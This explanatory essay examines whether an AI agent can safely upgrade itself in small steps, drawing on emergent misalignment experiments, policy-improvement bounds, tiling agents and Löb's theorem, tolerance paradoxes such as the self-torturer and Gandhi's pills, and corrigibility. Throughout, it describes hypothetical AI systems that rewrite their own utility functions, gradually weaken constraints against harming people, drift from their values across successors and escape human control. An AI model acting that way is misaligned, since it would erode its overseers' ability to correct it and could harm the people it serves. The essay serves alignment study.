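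Apparent repairs have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 benign examples and got nearly clean results on the standard questions, but with the Python instruction the model still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, at a rate of 0.41%. That rate is low, and the further training had clearly helped, but it had not restored the earlier version of the model.

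In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question the evidence on both damage and repair. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, this rapid recovery largely disappeared. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, but consider it less robust than earlier work had claimed. Their finding gives an agent that checks its own upgrades a second reason to be careful with tests, because a superficial feature such as length can make a fault seem to appear or disappear.

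### Controls that follow an update's reach

Since the length of an edit is a poor guide to how strictly to check it, a developer might instead consider how much of the system's later work the edit could affect. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models*, a proposal for AI systems that carry out open-ended research, that controls should depend on an update's "radius of effect". A script written for one task affects only that line of investigation. A change to the conditions under which the system applies a learned skill can affect many tasks. A change to the evaluator or to the system's permissions can change everything the system does afterwards.

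Yang and colleagues' examples of dangerous updates are all small. A program that generates test problems begins to leave out the difficult ones, an evaluator begins to reward agreement among the system's own parts, or a routine that retrieves past experience keeps returning the same family of strategies. In each case, measured performance can rise while the system's real ability narrows. Yang and colleagues would require only light checks for temporary analysis code, but much stricter ones for changes to long-term memory or the evaluator, and they would largely prevent the system from editing some components. Before each update, they would also require a statement of its expected effect and of the independent observation that would prove that expectation wrong.

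They offer this as a design principle and have not tested it against simpler rules. The principle also requires knowing an update's reach before making it. In written code, a developer can look up which functions use the one that changed. In a set of weights, the best available substitute is the kind of distance that Li and colleagues measured, which gives only a forecast of the update's reach.

### When small steps keep an old evaluation informative

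A proof in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, shows that old data can safely be used to judge a change if the change is small enough. The program follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The data used to judge whether a changed policy would earn more come from the old policy. From those data the program can estimate an action's advantage, which is the extra reward expected from taking that action once and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout.

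Let η be the total reward a policy can expect, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per time step. The program can predict the new policy's total as follows:

L(new) = η(old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

Here ρ_old(s) is how often the old policy visits state s, with later visits discounted in the same way. π_new(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a there, and A_old(s, a) is that action's advantage. The formula's weak point is that it combines the new policy's choices with the old policy's visits, even though the new policy may lead the program into states that the old one seldom reached.

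Sham Kakade and John Langford limited the resulting error in 2002 for policies that mix a little of a new policy into an old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies that choose actions with set probabilities:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − 4Mγα² / (1 − γ)²

M is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. α is the largest change in the policy at any single state. If α is 0.1, at most 10% of the probability in any state has moved from some actions to others.

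If the program follows a promising new policy in a share α of its choices, the predicted gain is proportional to α and the possible error to α². The guarantee depends on this square, because it makes the error shrink faster than the gain as α gets smaller. Suppose the predicted gain is 2α, and that γ = 0.9 and M = 1, which makes the error term 360α².

| Largest change α | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed change in reward |
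|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | −3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.036 | −0.016 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00036 | +0.00164 |

The prediction guarantees an improvement for the smallest step but not for the largest. If the program chooses each step to maximise the right-hand side of the bound, its expected reward never falls.

The proof assumes that the program knows every advantage exactly, and that it limits the change in every state, including states it has never visited. Schulman and colleagues note that steps small enough to satisfy the theory would be "very small". Their working method therefore limits the average change over the states the program actually visits, and takes larger steps. In their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, performance still tended to rise at each step. Later work justified part of this shortcut. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that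 uses the average change instead of the maximum, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) calculated the worst loss that a step of a given size can cause, which is small but no longer zero. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the original bound in work on training language models.

Emergent misalignment does not contradict the theorem, because α measures changes in the model's choices, not in its weights. If a model that gave almost no misaligned answers now gives them 20% of the time, then about a fifth of the probability has moved to misaligned answers on at least one question. By this measure, the fine-tuning was a large step. The results of Dubiński and colleagues also show that replacing the maximum with an average can hide a large change, since a model can change very little on the usual questions and a great deal on others.

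The theorem has a more serious limit for an agent that upgrades its own judgement. It assumes that the rewards and the environment stay fixed, so it covers changes to how the agent acts only while the standard for scoring those actions stays the same. It gives no assurance about an edit to that standard, such as one that lets the agent accept weaker evidence.

### Shared blind spots

Now suppose the edit really is small and nine of the ten faculties are unchanged. Premise 2 requires those nine to detect a fault in the tenth, but faculties with a common origin tend to miss the same faults. If each faculty catches 80% of faults, independently of the others, all nine will miss only about one fault in two million. But suppose 5% of faults are undetectable to all of them, because the same training produced all nine, and each independently catches 80% of the rest. One faculty alone then misses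 24% of faults, and nine or even ninety together miss 5%.

Yang and colleagues make the same point about reviewers of scientific results. Two AI reviewers may run on the same model, and two simulations may share assumptions about how the world works, so counting reviewers is misleading. They want researchers to report how the checks differ, such as in the data, the instruments or the method of analysis. So for an agent that upgrades itself, variety among its faculties can matter more than how many of them an edit leaves unchanged.

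Self-checking can help even when it is imperfect. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, a study of small models that check their own reasoning, proves that such checking guarantees an improvement if the rate of checking errors stays within certain bounds. The agent would need some way to establish that its own error rate is within those bounds, which is hard because it would have to measure errors it tends not to notice.

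A blind spot present at the start is also likely to stay. If an agent's nine faculties all ignored harm that takes more than ten years to appear, a new faculty that noticed such harm would vote against plans the others approve, and the check would count each of those votes as a mistake. The check would work against the one upgrade that could correct the flaw, and taking more, smaller steps would only repeat the problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has a related warning in its title. It studied language models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw, such as a habit of flattering the user, and then trained for consistency.

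### Agents that cannot approve their equals

An agent that demanded proof would not have to rely on agreement among its faculties. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found in 2013 that such an agent can have trouble even with very small steps, including a successor identical to itself. They studied tiling agents, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft, describes as agents that will approve the construction of very similar agents. The design, including its goals, then repeats like a pattern of tiles. A later call for research partners, *seeking collaborators*, applies the term to sets of properties, which tile if agents that have them, and whose successors have them, will not modify them away.

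The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which also kept Weaver's machine from relying on its assistant's report. Suppose a parent agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system S that the action is good, and tries to build a child agent that follows the same rule.

1. To approve the child, the parent must prove that whatever the child does will be good.
2. It cannot go through the child's decisions one by one, because the child will face situations that have not yet arisen.
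3. From the child's code, it can prove a general statement: if the child takes action b, then S proves that b is good.
4. To get from there to "b is good", it needs a further principle, that if S proves b is good, then b is good.
5. By Löb's theorem, S cannot prove this principle in general, so the parent cannot approve the child.

The obstacle arises even when the child is identical to the parent, because S has to prove its own soundness. Making the child more like the parent therefore does not remove it. The parent could approve a child that reasons in a weaker system, T, if S consists of T plus an axiom that T is sound. But that child could approve only a grandchild that reasons in a still weaker system. Each generation gives up one soundness axiom, so a chain that starts with 100 of them runs out after 100 steps.

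There are several ways round the problem, each with a drawback. The agent can make an exception for edits that provably leave all its choices the same, since it then has to show only that nothing has been lost. This would allow the faster memory search, but not any change meant to improve judgement.

Another proposal lets the parent accept the child if it can prove only that the child will always have a proof that its action is good, which step 3 already provides. This establishes that the child's actions will be provably good in S, but not that they will be good. Anyone who trusts S can draw that further conclusion, but the agent has to draw it without proof. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept their mathematics and see no great harm in this. They argue that if S is sound, an agent can safely rely on what a copy of itself has proved, even if it cannot prove that S is sound. The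 reply is that the agent's safety then rests on an assumption that none of its checks can test. Weaver's notion of assertibility has a similar drawback.

A third way to avoid the obstacle is to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing this, also in 2013, though he did not show that agents that reason with probabilities tile. Demski and colleagues make a first attempt to show it for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. One contributor to the discussion of *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and used less suspicious-looking methods. MIRI, which published much of the work on proof, conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It defended the work because proof was the best formal model then available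 of how an agent can reason about its successors. An agent that reasons with probabilities can approve a successor that is its equal, but any approval it gives may be wrong, even when the step is small.

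## How tolerated errors add up

An agent that cannot prove its upgrades sound has to judge them from a limited number of trials, which cannot reveal very small losses. Suppose the current version is right 80% of the time, and the agent tests it and a proposed successor on separate sets of cases. The agent would need about 13,000 cases for each version before a difference of one percentage point stood out clearly from chance. With fewer cases, it must either reject many harmless upgrades or let some small losses through. A practical check therefore usually includes a tolerance, ε, and the agent accepts a new version unless it seems worse than the current one by more than ε.

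The total of these losses over a long chain of upgrades depends on whether they are in the same direction and whether anything corrects them. The problem arises even if the standard of judgement never changes, so that every version can be scored on the same scale. An agent whose standard also shifts has further problems.

### Approval with a tolerance is not transitive

Let q(n) be the score of version n. The check approves version n + 1 if

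q(n + 1) ≥ q(n) − ε

If the agent accepts a loss of up to ε = 0.01 at each upgrade, a version that scores 0.79 can replace one that scores 0.80, and a version that scores 0.78 can then replace that one. The agent would have rejected 0.78 as a direct replacement for 0.80. "No worse by more than ε" is not transitive, which means it can hold between each version and the next without holding between the first and the last. Over n approvals in a row, the total loss can reach n × ε. Medical software can get worse in this way if its makers compare each update only with the one before.

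The relation "strictly better on one fixed scale" is transitive, so premise 4 holds for such a scale. But the agent sees only measured scores, which can differ from the real ones. If it adopts whichever version measures better, it will sometimes adopt a slightly worse version that scored higher by chance. Small losses therefore get through even though the rule has no explicit tolerance for them.

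A tolerance does more damage when an upgrade brings a benefit of another kind, because the agent then has a reason to pick the slightly worse version every time. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, analyse a common way of making such choices. If two options are nearly equal in one respect, people ignore that respect and decide on the other. Voorhoeve and Binmore's example concerns job applicants, but its numbers also fit three versions of an agent:

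| Version | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the agent ignores a difference of one point in accuracy, but lets accuracy decide when the difference is larger. It replaces A with B because B is faster and only one point less accurate, then replaces B with C for the same reason. But if it has to choose between A and C, it picks A, because C is two points less accurate. The psychologist Amos Tversky got subjects to make circular choices like this. When he told them what they had done, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

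### Three ways for losses to accumulate

Suppose the scale has no upper or lower limit, and ε = 0.01. If every step loses the full 0.01, the total loss after n steps is 0.01 × n, which reaches 1.0 after 100 steps.

If each step is equally likely to gain or lose 0.01, independently of the others, most of the changes cancel out. The variance of a sum of independent changes is the sum of their variances, so after n steps the typical distance from the starting score is

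0.01 × √n

This is 0.1 after 100 steps. The agent is as likely to end up above its starting score as below it.

In the remaining case, every step loses 0.01, but a correction first removes a tenth of the error that has already accumulated. If e(n) is the accumulated error after n steps, then

e(n + 1) = 0.9 × e(n) + 0.01

The error stops growing when the correction removes as much as the new step adds. If each step adds 0.01 and the correction removes a tenth of the accumulated error, the error levels off at 0.1. In general, it levels off at ε/r, where ε is the error each step adds and r is the share of the accumulated error that the correction removes. If the correction removed only 1% per step, the error would approach 1.0.

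| Steps | Every step loses 0.01 | Gains and losses at random | Every step loses 0.01, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

After 100 steps the two right-hand columns agree, but random errors go on growing and corrected ones do not.

Random errors also stay small only if gains and losses balance. If 60% of steps lose 0.01 and 40% gain it, the average loss is 0.002 per step. The expected total loss exceeds the random variation after about 24 steps and reaches 20 after 10,000. A slight imbalance is likely when all of an agent's faculties share a blind spot. If they all ignore slow-acting harm, upgrades that save time by ignoring it will keep passing, and nothing will favour upgrades that do the opposite.

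To make the correction in the right-hand column, which removes a tenth of the accumulated error, the agent needs some measure of how far it has moved in total. The step-by-step check does not provide this, because it compares only neighbouring versions, which differ by at most 0.01.

### What "mostly intact" means over a long chain

The case for small steps relies on the unchanged part of the checker, and over a chain that part shrinks. Suppose each upgrade replaces a random 1% of the checker, sometimes including parts that earlier upgrades have already replaced. The share of the original that survives n steps is, on average,

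0.99ⁿ

After 100 steps, 37% of the original remains, and after 300 steps, 5% remains. If the agent replaced the parts in order, without repeats, none of the original would remain after 100 steps.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity, which helps to describe how tolerated errors add up. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience or an intention that the person later carries out. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when there are at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being eight, yet be continuous with the child she was because each day of her life was strongly connected to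 the next.

Suppose two versions of the checker are strongly connected if the later one keeps at least half of the earlier one's parts. Versions up to 68 steps apart are then strongly connected, so version 0 is strongly connected to version 68, and version 68 to version 136. But version 136 keeps only about a quarter of version 0's parts, so those two are not strongly connected. Strong connectedness, like "no worse by more than ε", is therefore not transitive, while continuity and "better" are.

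When an agent reports that its checker was mostly intact at every step, it is reporting strong connectedness between neighbouring versions, meaning that each upgrade was judged by a checker 99% of which that upgrade did not alter. Over the whole chain, this implies only continuity, and an agent can be continuous with its starting version while keeping almost none of it. The new parts may be better than the old, but the surviving 5% of the original can't guarantee that they are.

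### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the moral philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) describes a man who accepts a long series of negligible losses and ends up with a terrible one. The man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he cannot feel the difference. Each week he may first try out different settings. He then either leaves the dial where it was or moves it up by one for $10,000, and he can never move it back down. Every increase seems worth the money, but at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off.

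Quinn's case raises two questions. If every increase was reasonable, what was the man's mistake? And if he stops at a sensible setting, what justifies turning down another $10,000 to avoid an increase he can't feel?

Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the description contradicts itself. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels the same as the one below it, then setting 1,000 is painless too. At least one pair of neighbouring settings must differ in how often the man would call them painful, even if he can't tell them apart when he compares only those two. He might feel no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% at setting 11. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that he compare distant settings with setting 0, by asking what payment would make him indifferent between staying at 0 and moving to each. He might find that setting 11, with its $110,000, is worth $60,000 to him, but that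 he would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749 and its $7.49 million. Each setting then has a single value, so his comparisons between settings are transitive.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argued in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that better measurement would not remove the puzzle. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker who enjoys every cigarette equally faces the same choice each time. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, and no measurement will find a point at which another stops being worth it. An agent that accepts a tiny chance of a ruinous fault with every upgrade is in the same position.

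Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. They call this top-down irrationality. Someone writing a book must spend many hours on it, but no particular minute is necessary. They can stop to read one more newspaper article without ruining the project, but if they always do so, the book won't get written. In their view, the self-torturer has a similarly vague project of living a life relatively free of pain. To carry it out, he must stop somewhere in an acceptable range of settings, and he may refuse the money at a particular setting even though the project doesn't determine which one. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this argument does not extend to most vague projects and fails even for the self-torturer.

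Quinn thought the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, as long as he correctly foresaw the later facts. Michael Bratman defended a similar plan, arguing that anyone who abandons it can expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a man who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has done nothing obviously irrational. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that plans can't explain the mistake of someone who never made one and still went to 1,000. He proposes judging the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted any.

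These philosophers disagree about what rationality requires, but each solution uses something that a comparison of neighbouring settings leaves out: a distant baseline, a plan, or the series as a whole. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's variant of the puzzle, an amnesiac self-torturer forgets each earlier increase, attributes his pain to an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable at every step, even though he ends in agony. An agent that compares each upgrade only with its current version, and keeps no record of how far it has changed, deprives itself of the same information.

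The puzzle differs from self-improvement in two ways. The man cannot turn the dial back, whereas an agent may have stored its earlier versions. He also dislikes pain throughout, so he recognises at the end that he has gone too far.

### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked which weaknesses in an agent get worse when it can rewrite itself. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges changes by its present goals. Tětek and colleagues relaxed the assumption of perfection in four ways. An agent may:

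- sometimes choose a worse option than the best one by its own goals
- have slightly wrong goals
- have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment
- discount the future too heavily

In the model, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each time step and chooses the policy it will follow at the next. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the highest discounted total reward it can expect from any point onwards is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The table gives the worst-case limits on the loss when the error, ε, is 0.01. For goals, the agent misjudges any reward by at most ε. For beliefs, ε limits the error in the probabilities, and for choices, it limits the shortfall in the total reward that the agent expects at the start.

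| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1 / (1 − γ) | 0.01 at the start, 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, 10 after 66 |
| Wrong goals | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 at any time |
| Wrong beliefs | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at any time |

Here t is the time step, starting from 1, and the loss is measured from t onwards. The limit on the loss from discounting too much does not grow with time either, but it can be large. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 when 0.99 is correct can lose about 87 out of a possible 100.

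Only imperfect choices can make the loss grow exponentially. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal has no reason to replace that goal, because any other would do worse when judged by it. The agent keeps making the same mistake, but the mistake doesn't grow. The same reasoning applies to wrong beliefs and impatience. An agent that chooses imperfectly, however, may adopt a successor that is worse even by the agent's own standard.

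The proof takes only a few lines. A loss of δ from time t onwards counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when the agent looks ahead from the start. An agent whose choices cost it at most ε, as seen from the start, must therefore satisfy

γᵗ⁻¹ × δ ≤ ε, and so δ ≤ ε / γᵗ⁻¹

Tětek and colleagues also describe an agent that comes close to this limit. With the numbers above, it acts perfectly for 66 steps while adopting a new policy at each one, and earns nothing from then on. At the start, the failure is so distant that it lowers the expected total by less than 0.01, but by step 67 the loss is the full 10.

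The exponential growth therefore comes from discounting, and does not require one mistake to cause another. The theorem assumes that the agent is within its tolerance only at the start. If every later version also had to be within 0.01 of the best available policy, measured from its own time onward, the loss could never exceed 0.01. But that is much harder to check than whether a new version is better than the current one, because the agent has to know roughly how good the best available policy is.

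Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that an agent with imperfect choices may do better. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside corrects it. Even so, the result counts against agents upgrading themselves with a tolerance, because setting a tolerance means deliberately accepting imperfect choices.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

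Drift can also speed up without any discounting, because a damaged checker lets larger faults through even if its standard stays the same. Suppose each step adds 0.01 plus 5% of the accumulated error:

e(n + 1) = 1.05 × e(n) + 0.01

After 10 steps the error is 0.13, close to the 0.10 that steady losses would produce. After 100 steps it is 26, while steady losses would produce 1.0.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, considers a future in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It says it is also possible that the models will prove aligned and capable enough to find new solutions to the problem, or wise enough to stop development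 if they don't. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which path they are on.

The essay doesn't estimate how fast misalignment might compound, but it has some evidence about checking. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic also found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so the review would have helped, but about two thirds would still have got through. If changes arrive faster and checking capacity doesn't keep up, more errors will accumulate between corrections.

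A blog post by engineering87 that borrows the essay's title, *When AI Builds Itself*, uses a short simulation to show how errors accumulate. The program draws 60 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 60 more from the new curve, and repeats. Each fit underestimates the variance by an average of one part in 60, so after 40 rounds the average variance is only about half what it was. Rare values disappear first. Adding some numbers from the original curve in every round slows the loss, because those numbers are unaffected by errors in earlier fits.

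### Repair and its target

Small errors need not add up to a large one if something pulls the agent back toward its goals between upgrades. In *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building this pull into the agent. Its goals would pervade its memories, habits and ways of making decisions, so that it would regrow a goal if someone deleted the explicit statement of it. He compares this to a person's honesty, which is not a sentence stored in one place in the brain. The paper's mathematics treats distance from the goal as a number that upgrades and accidental damage increase and repair reduces.

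Goertzel's main result is that total drift stays below a fixed limit, however long the chain of changes, if the repair between changes always more than offsets the next round of change and damage. If repair is too weak, the agent can lose its goals completely in a finite number of steps, even though each step looks fine on its own.

The arithmetic above behaves similarly. If a damaged checker adds 5% of the accumulated error at each step and repair removes 10%, the error levels off at 0.2. If the damage adds 12%, the same repair is too weak, and the error reaches 3.1 after 100 steps and about 190 after 300. In this second case the error is only 0.11 after ten steps, so an observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart early on.

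Goertzel thinks an agent needs both repair and checking. If it vets every deliberate change but cannot repair itself, it will slowly lose its goals through forgetting and corruption, and if it repairs itself well but vets nothing, it can lose them in a single oversized upgrade. He also concludes that an upgrade need not bring the agent closer to its goals, as long as it causes limited disruption and leaves enough time for repair before the next one. He suggests measuring the strength of repair by deleting a goal, or the memories that support it, from a copy of the agent and timing the recovery. When he wrote, he had proofs and a plan for experiments, but no measurements.

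The strength of a correction matters less if it measures error from the wrong version. Suppose again that each step loses 0.01 and that a correction removes a tenth of the error. If the correction measures error from the starting version, the total loss levels off at 0.1. If it measures error only from the previous version, it recovers just 0.001 per step, and the total loss reaches 0.9 after 100 steps.

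Steering back to the starting version can limit real improvement. Suppose each upgrade is a real improvement worth 0.01, and the repair process can't distinguish improvement from damage. The total gain then also levels off at 0.1, whereas without repair it would have reached 1.0. A reader of Goertzel's post similarly objected that the dial measures movement away from the present goal but not whether that movement is damage or a justified revision, so an agent that holds a goal deeply may treat a correction as an injury and undo it.

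*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument for building corrigible agents, which help their overseers correct them. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if those are a distorted copy of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist or grow. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can do so even while it is partly mistaken about those preferences, because it knows that the overseer would want the mistakes to shrink. Christiano compares the result to a basin of attraction, a region from which a system tends to move towards the same end point. If an agent starts close enough to being corrigible, each successor would be more corrigible than the last.

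This target allows improvements that the overseer wants. But the agent must start inside the basin, which may be wide for some kinds of error and narrow for others. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that the basin image is essentially an abstract description of engineers who test a system, find problems, understand them and design fixes. Corrigibility is necessary because an agent without it would generally have reasons to interfere with that work. On this reading, the agent accepts corrections but the engineers must supply them, so the pull towards the bottom of the basin is limited by the engineers' ability to find what has gone wrong.

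Accumulated errors are easier to detect than single ones. If an agent is right 80% of the time, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes about 13,000 trials of each version, but detecting a drop of ten points takes only about 150. Losses too small for the check at each step to catch can therefore become obvious once they add up, provided the latest version is compared with one from before most of them occurred.

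## When each version judges by its own new standard

Comparing the latest version of an agent with a much earlier one reveals accumulated losses only if whoever makes the comparison still counts them as losses. Quinn's self-torturer can recognise his losses because his dislike of pain never changes. But an agent whose upgrades change its standard of judgement may look back and approve of every step, including steps that the first version would have refused.

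### Gandhi and the pills

The best-known illustration comes from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. The next offer is $1 million for a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

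Suppose that every version of Gandhi would accept a drop of at most five percentage points from his present level. The original wants to stop at 95%. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and his limit is 90%.

| Pill | Reluctance of the version that decides | Lowest level he accepts | Level after the pill | Would the original accept that level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 99% | Yes |
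| 5 | 96% | 91% | 95% | Yes |
| 6 | 95% | 90% | 94% | No |
| 50 | 51% | 46% | 50% | No |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% | No |

No version of Gandhi breaks his own rule, yet the last one goes on a killing spree. This happens partly because the losses each version tolerates add up. Keeping a record of the total might save the self-torturer, but it would not save Gandhi, because 50%-Gandhi will probably read the full history of his pills and conclude that the original Gandhi was oversensitive.

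The five-point rule is an assumption, and Gandhi might behave differently without it. Suppose instead that each version puts a price on the harm the next pill would do, and takes the pill if the price is below $1 million. The original prices the harm of the sixth pill at $1.04 million and would refuse it. 95%-Gandhi minds murder 5% less, so he prices the same harm at $0.99 million and takes the pill. If the original's price had been $1.10 million, 95%-Gandhi's would have been $1.045 million, and he would have stopped where the original wanted. Once he has taken the sixth pill, he will keep going if his concern falls at least as fast, in proportion, as the harm of each further pill rises. If the harm rises faster, he may stop. A changing standard therefore doesn't always lead to a slide, but an agent would have to know both rates to be sure of avoiding one.

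### Failing to foresee and failing to bind

Gandhi can go wrong in two ways. He may not foresee what 95%-Gandhi will approve, in which case he takes the first pill intending to stop after the fifth. Or he may foresee it but have no way to hold 95%-Gandhi to the plan. Then his only options are no pills or 100, and the original Gandhi will choose none. He remains a pacifist, but he gives up $5 million to avoid a change he considered harmless. Alexander thinks this refusal is odd too, since 99%-Gandhi might act almost exactly as the original does.

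Foresight may also come too late. *Value drift threat models*, a forum post about AI systems that build their own successors, describes three possible reactions from a system that notices its values shifting from one successor to the next. It might stop the shift. It might call the shift correct moral reasoning, as people now describe the change from accepting slavery to abhorring it. Or it might be unable to stop, like an addict trying to quit. The post suggests that a liking for tools and power would survive, because every generation has a use for them, but that concern for humans might not, because each successor would have a slightly different idea of what such concern means.

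### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent can safely have the power to change itself. In their model, the agent acts in a series of time steps, and at each step it can replace its decision rule or its utility function with practically any other. Let u₁ be its present utility function, u₂, u₃ and so on the functions its later versions will have, and γ the discount factor. The result depends on how the agent values the future:

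| Type of agent | What it tries to maximise | Who it assumes will act later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u₂ + γu₃ + γ²u₄ + … | Makes no difference to the result | Gives itself a utility function that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | u₁ + γu₁ + γ²u₁ + … | Its present self | Is indifferent to changing itself, so may do damage by accident |
| Realistic | u₁ + γu₁ + γ²u₁ + … | Its later selves as they will really be | Makes only changes that cost nothing by u₁ |

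In the paper's example, an agent that earns rewards for winning at chess finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. The hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then, so it chooses one that always returns 1, which gives every possible future the highest possible value. The realistic agent judges the future by its current function, which rewards winning. It predicts that a successor satisfied with any move will lose games, so it leaves its utility function alone.

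The proof for realistic agents works by induction. Suppose the present version makes the best possible choices by u₁. Adopting a successor that would choose worse in some situation that could really arise would give it a lower expected total than keeping its present decision rule, so it will not adopt that successor. Any successor it does adopt therefore also makes the best possible choices by u₁, and the same argument applies to the next change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that it also holds for an agent that breaks ties in any way.

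So the ability to self-modify is harmless if the agent anticipates the consequences of each change and judges the whole future by its present utility function. Gandhi judges each pill by his present values, but he fails to anticipate the consequences. He plans as though his original self will still be there to refuse the sixth pill, which makes him an ignorant agent in the table's sense.

A realistic Gandhi would refuse the first pill unless he could become someone who is at 95% and determined to stay there. In the model he could, because an agent there can adopt almost any decision rule, including one that takes five pills and then stops. But the pills don't allow this, because they lower his reluctance to murder and his reluctance to take more pills together. The theorem protects an agent from harm as judged by its own standard, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent with a limited choice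 of successors can get the benefits of a small change.

The condition also requires a lot of foresight. The agent must know how each of its actions would change it, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues would like to relax. It must also predict the choices of every later version, not just the next one, even though later versions may be smarter than it is and, by the Vingean principle, impossible to predict in detail. Tětek and colleagues showed that the guarantee fails for agents that choose slightly imperfectly. They doubted that such an agent would necessarily be more careful if it knew how imperfect it was, because its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

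### Misjudging a successor's willingness to change

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, a 2018 forum post inspired by the Gandhi story, applies the first of Gandhi's two failures to AI. An agent obeys some constraint, such as a strong reluctance to hurt people, and would decide faster if it obeyed it a little less strictly. It is confident that it would still never hurt anyone at 95% of its present strictness, so it makes that change. The next version reasons the same way from its own starting point and reduces its strictness to 95% of 95%, or 90.25% of the original. After ten rounds, strictness is down to about 60%.

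To prevent this, the agent has to predict how lowering the constraint will affect its willingness to lower it again, which means predicting a mind more capable than its own. A change also might not affect what the agent approves until ten versions later, so a rule against adjusting the same setting twice in a row would not be enough.

The damage can also stay hidden until the agent gains a new ability. In one of the post's examples, an AI that wants people to be well gives slightly more weight to brain chemistry and slightly less to things like purpose, and repeats the adjustment over many versions. Its behaviour looks fine until the AI can drug all of humanity into permanent euphoria.

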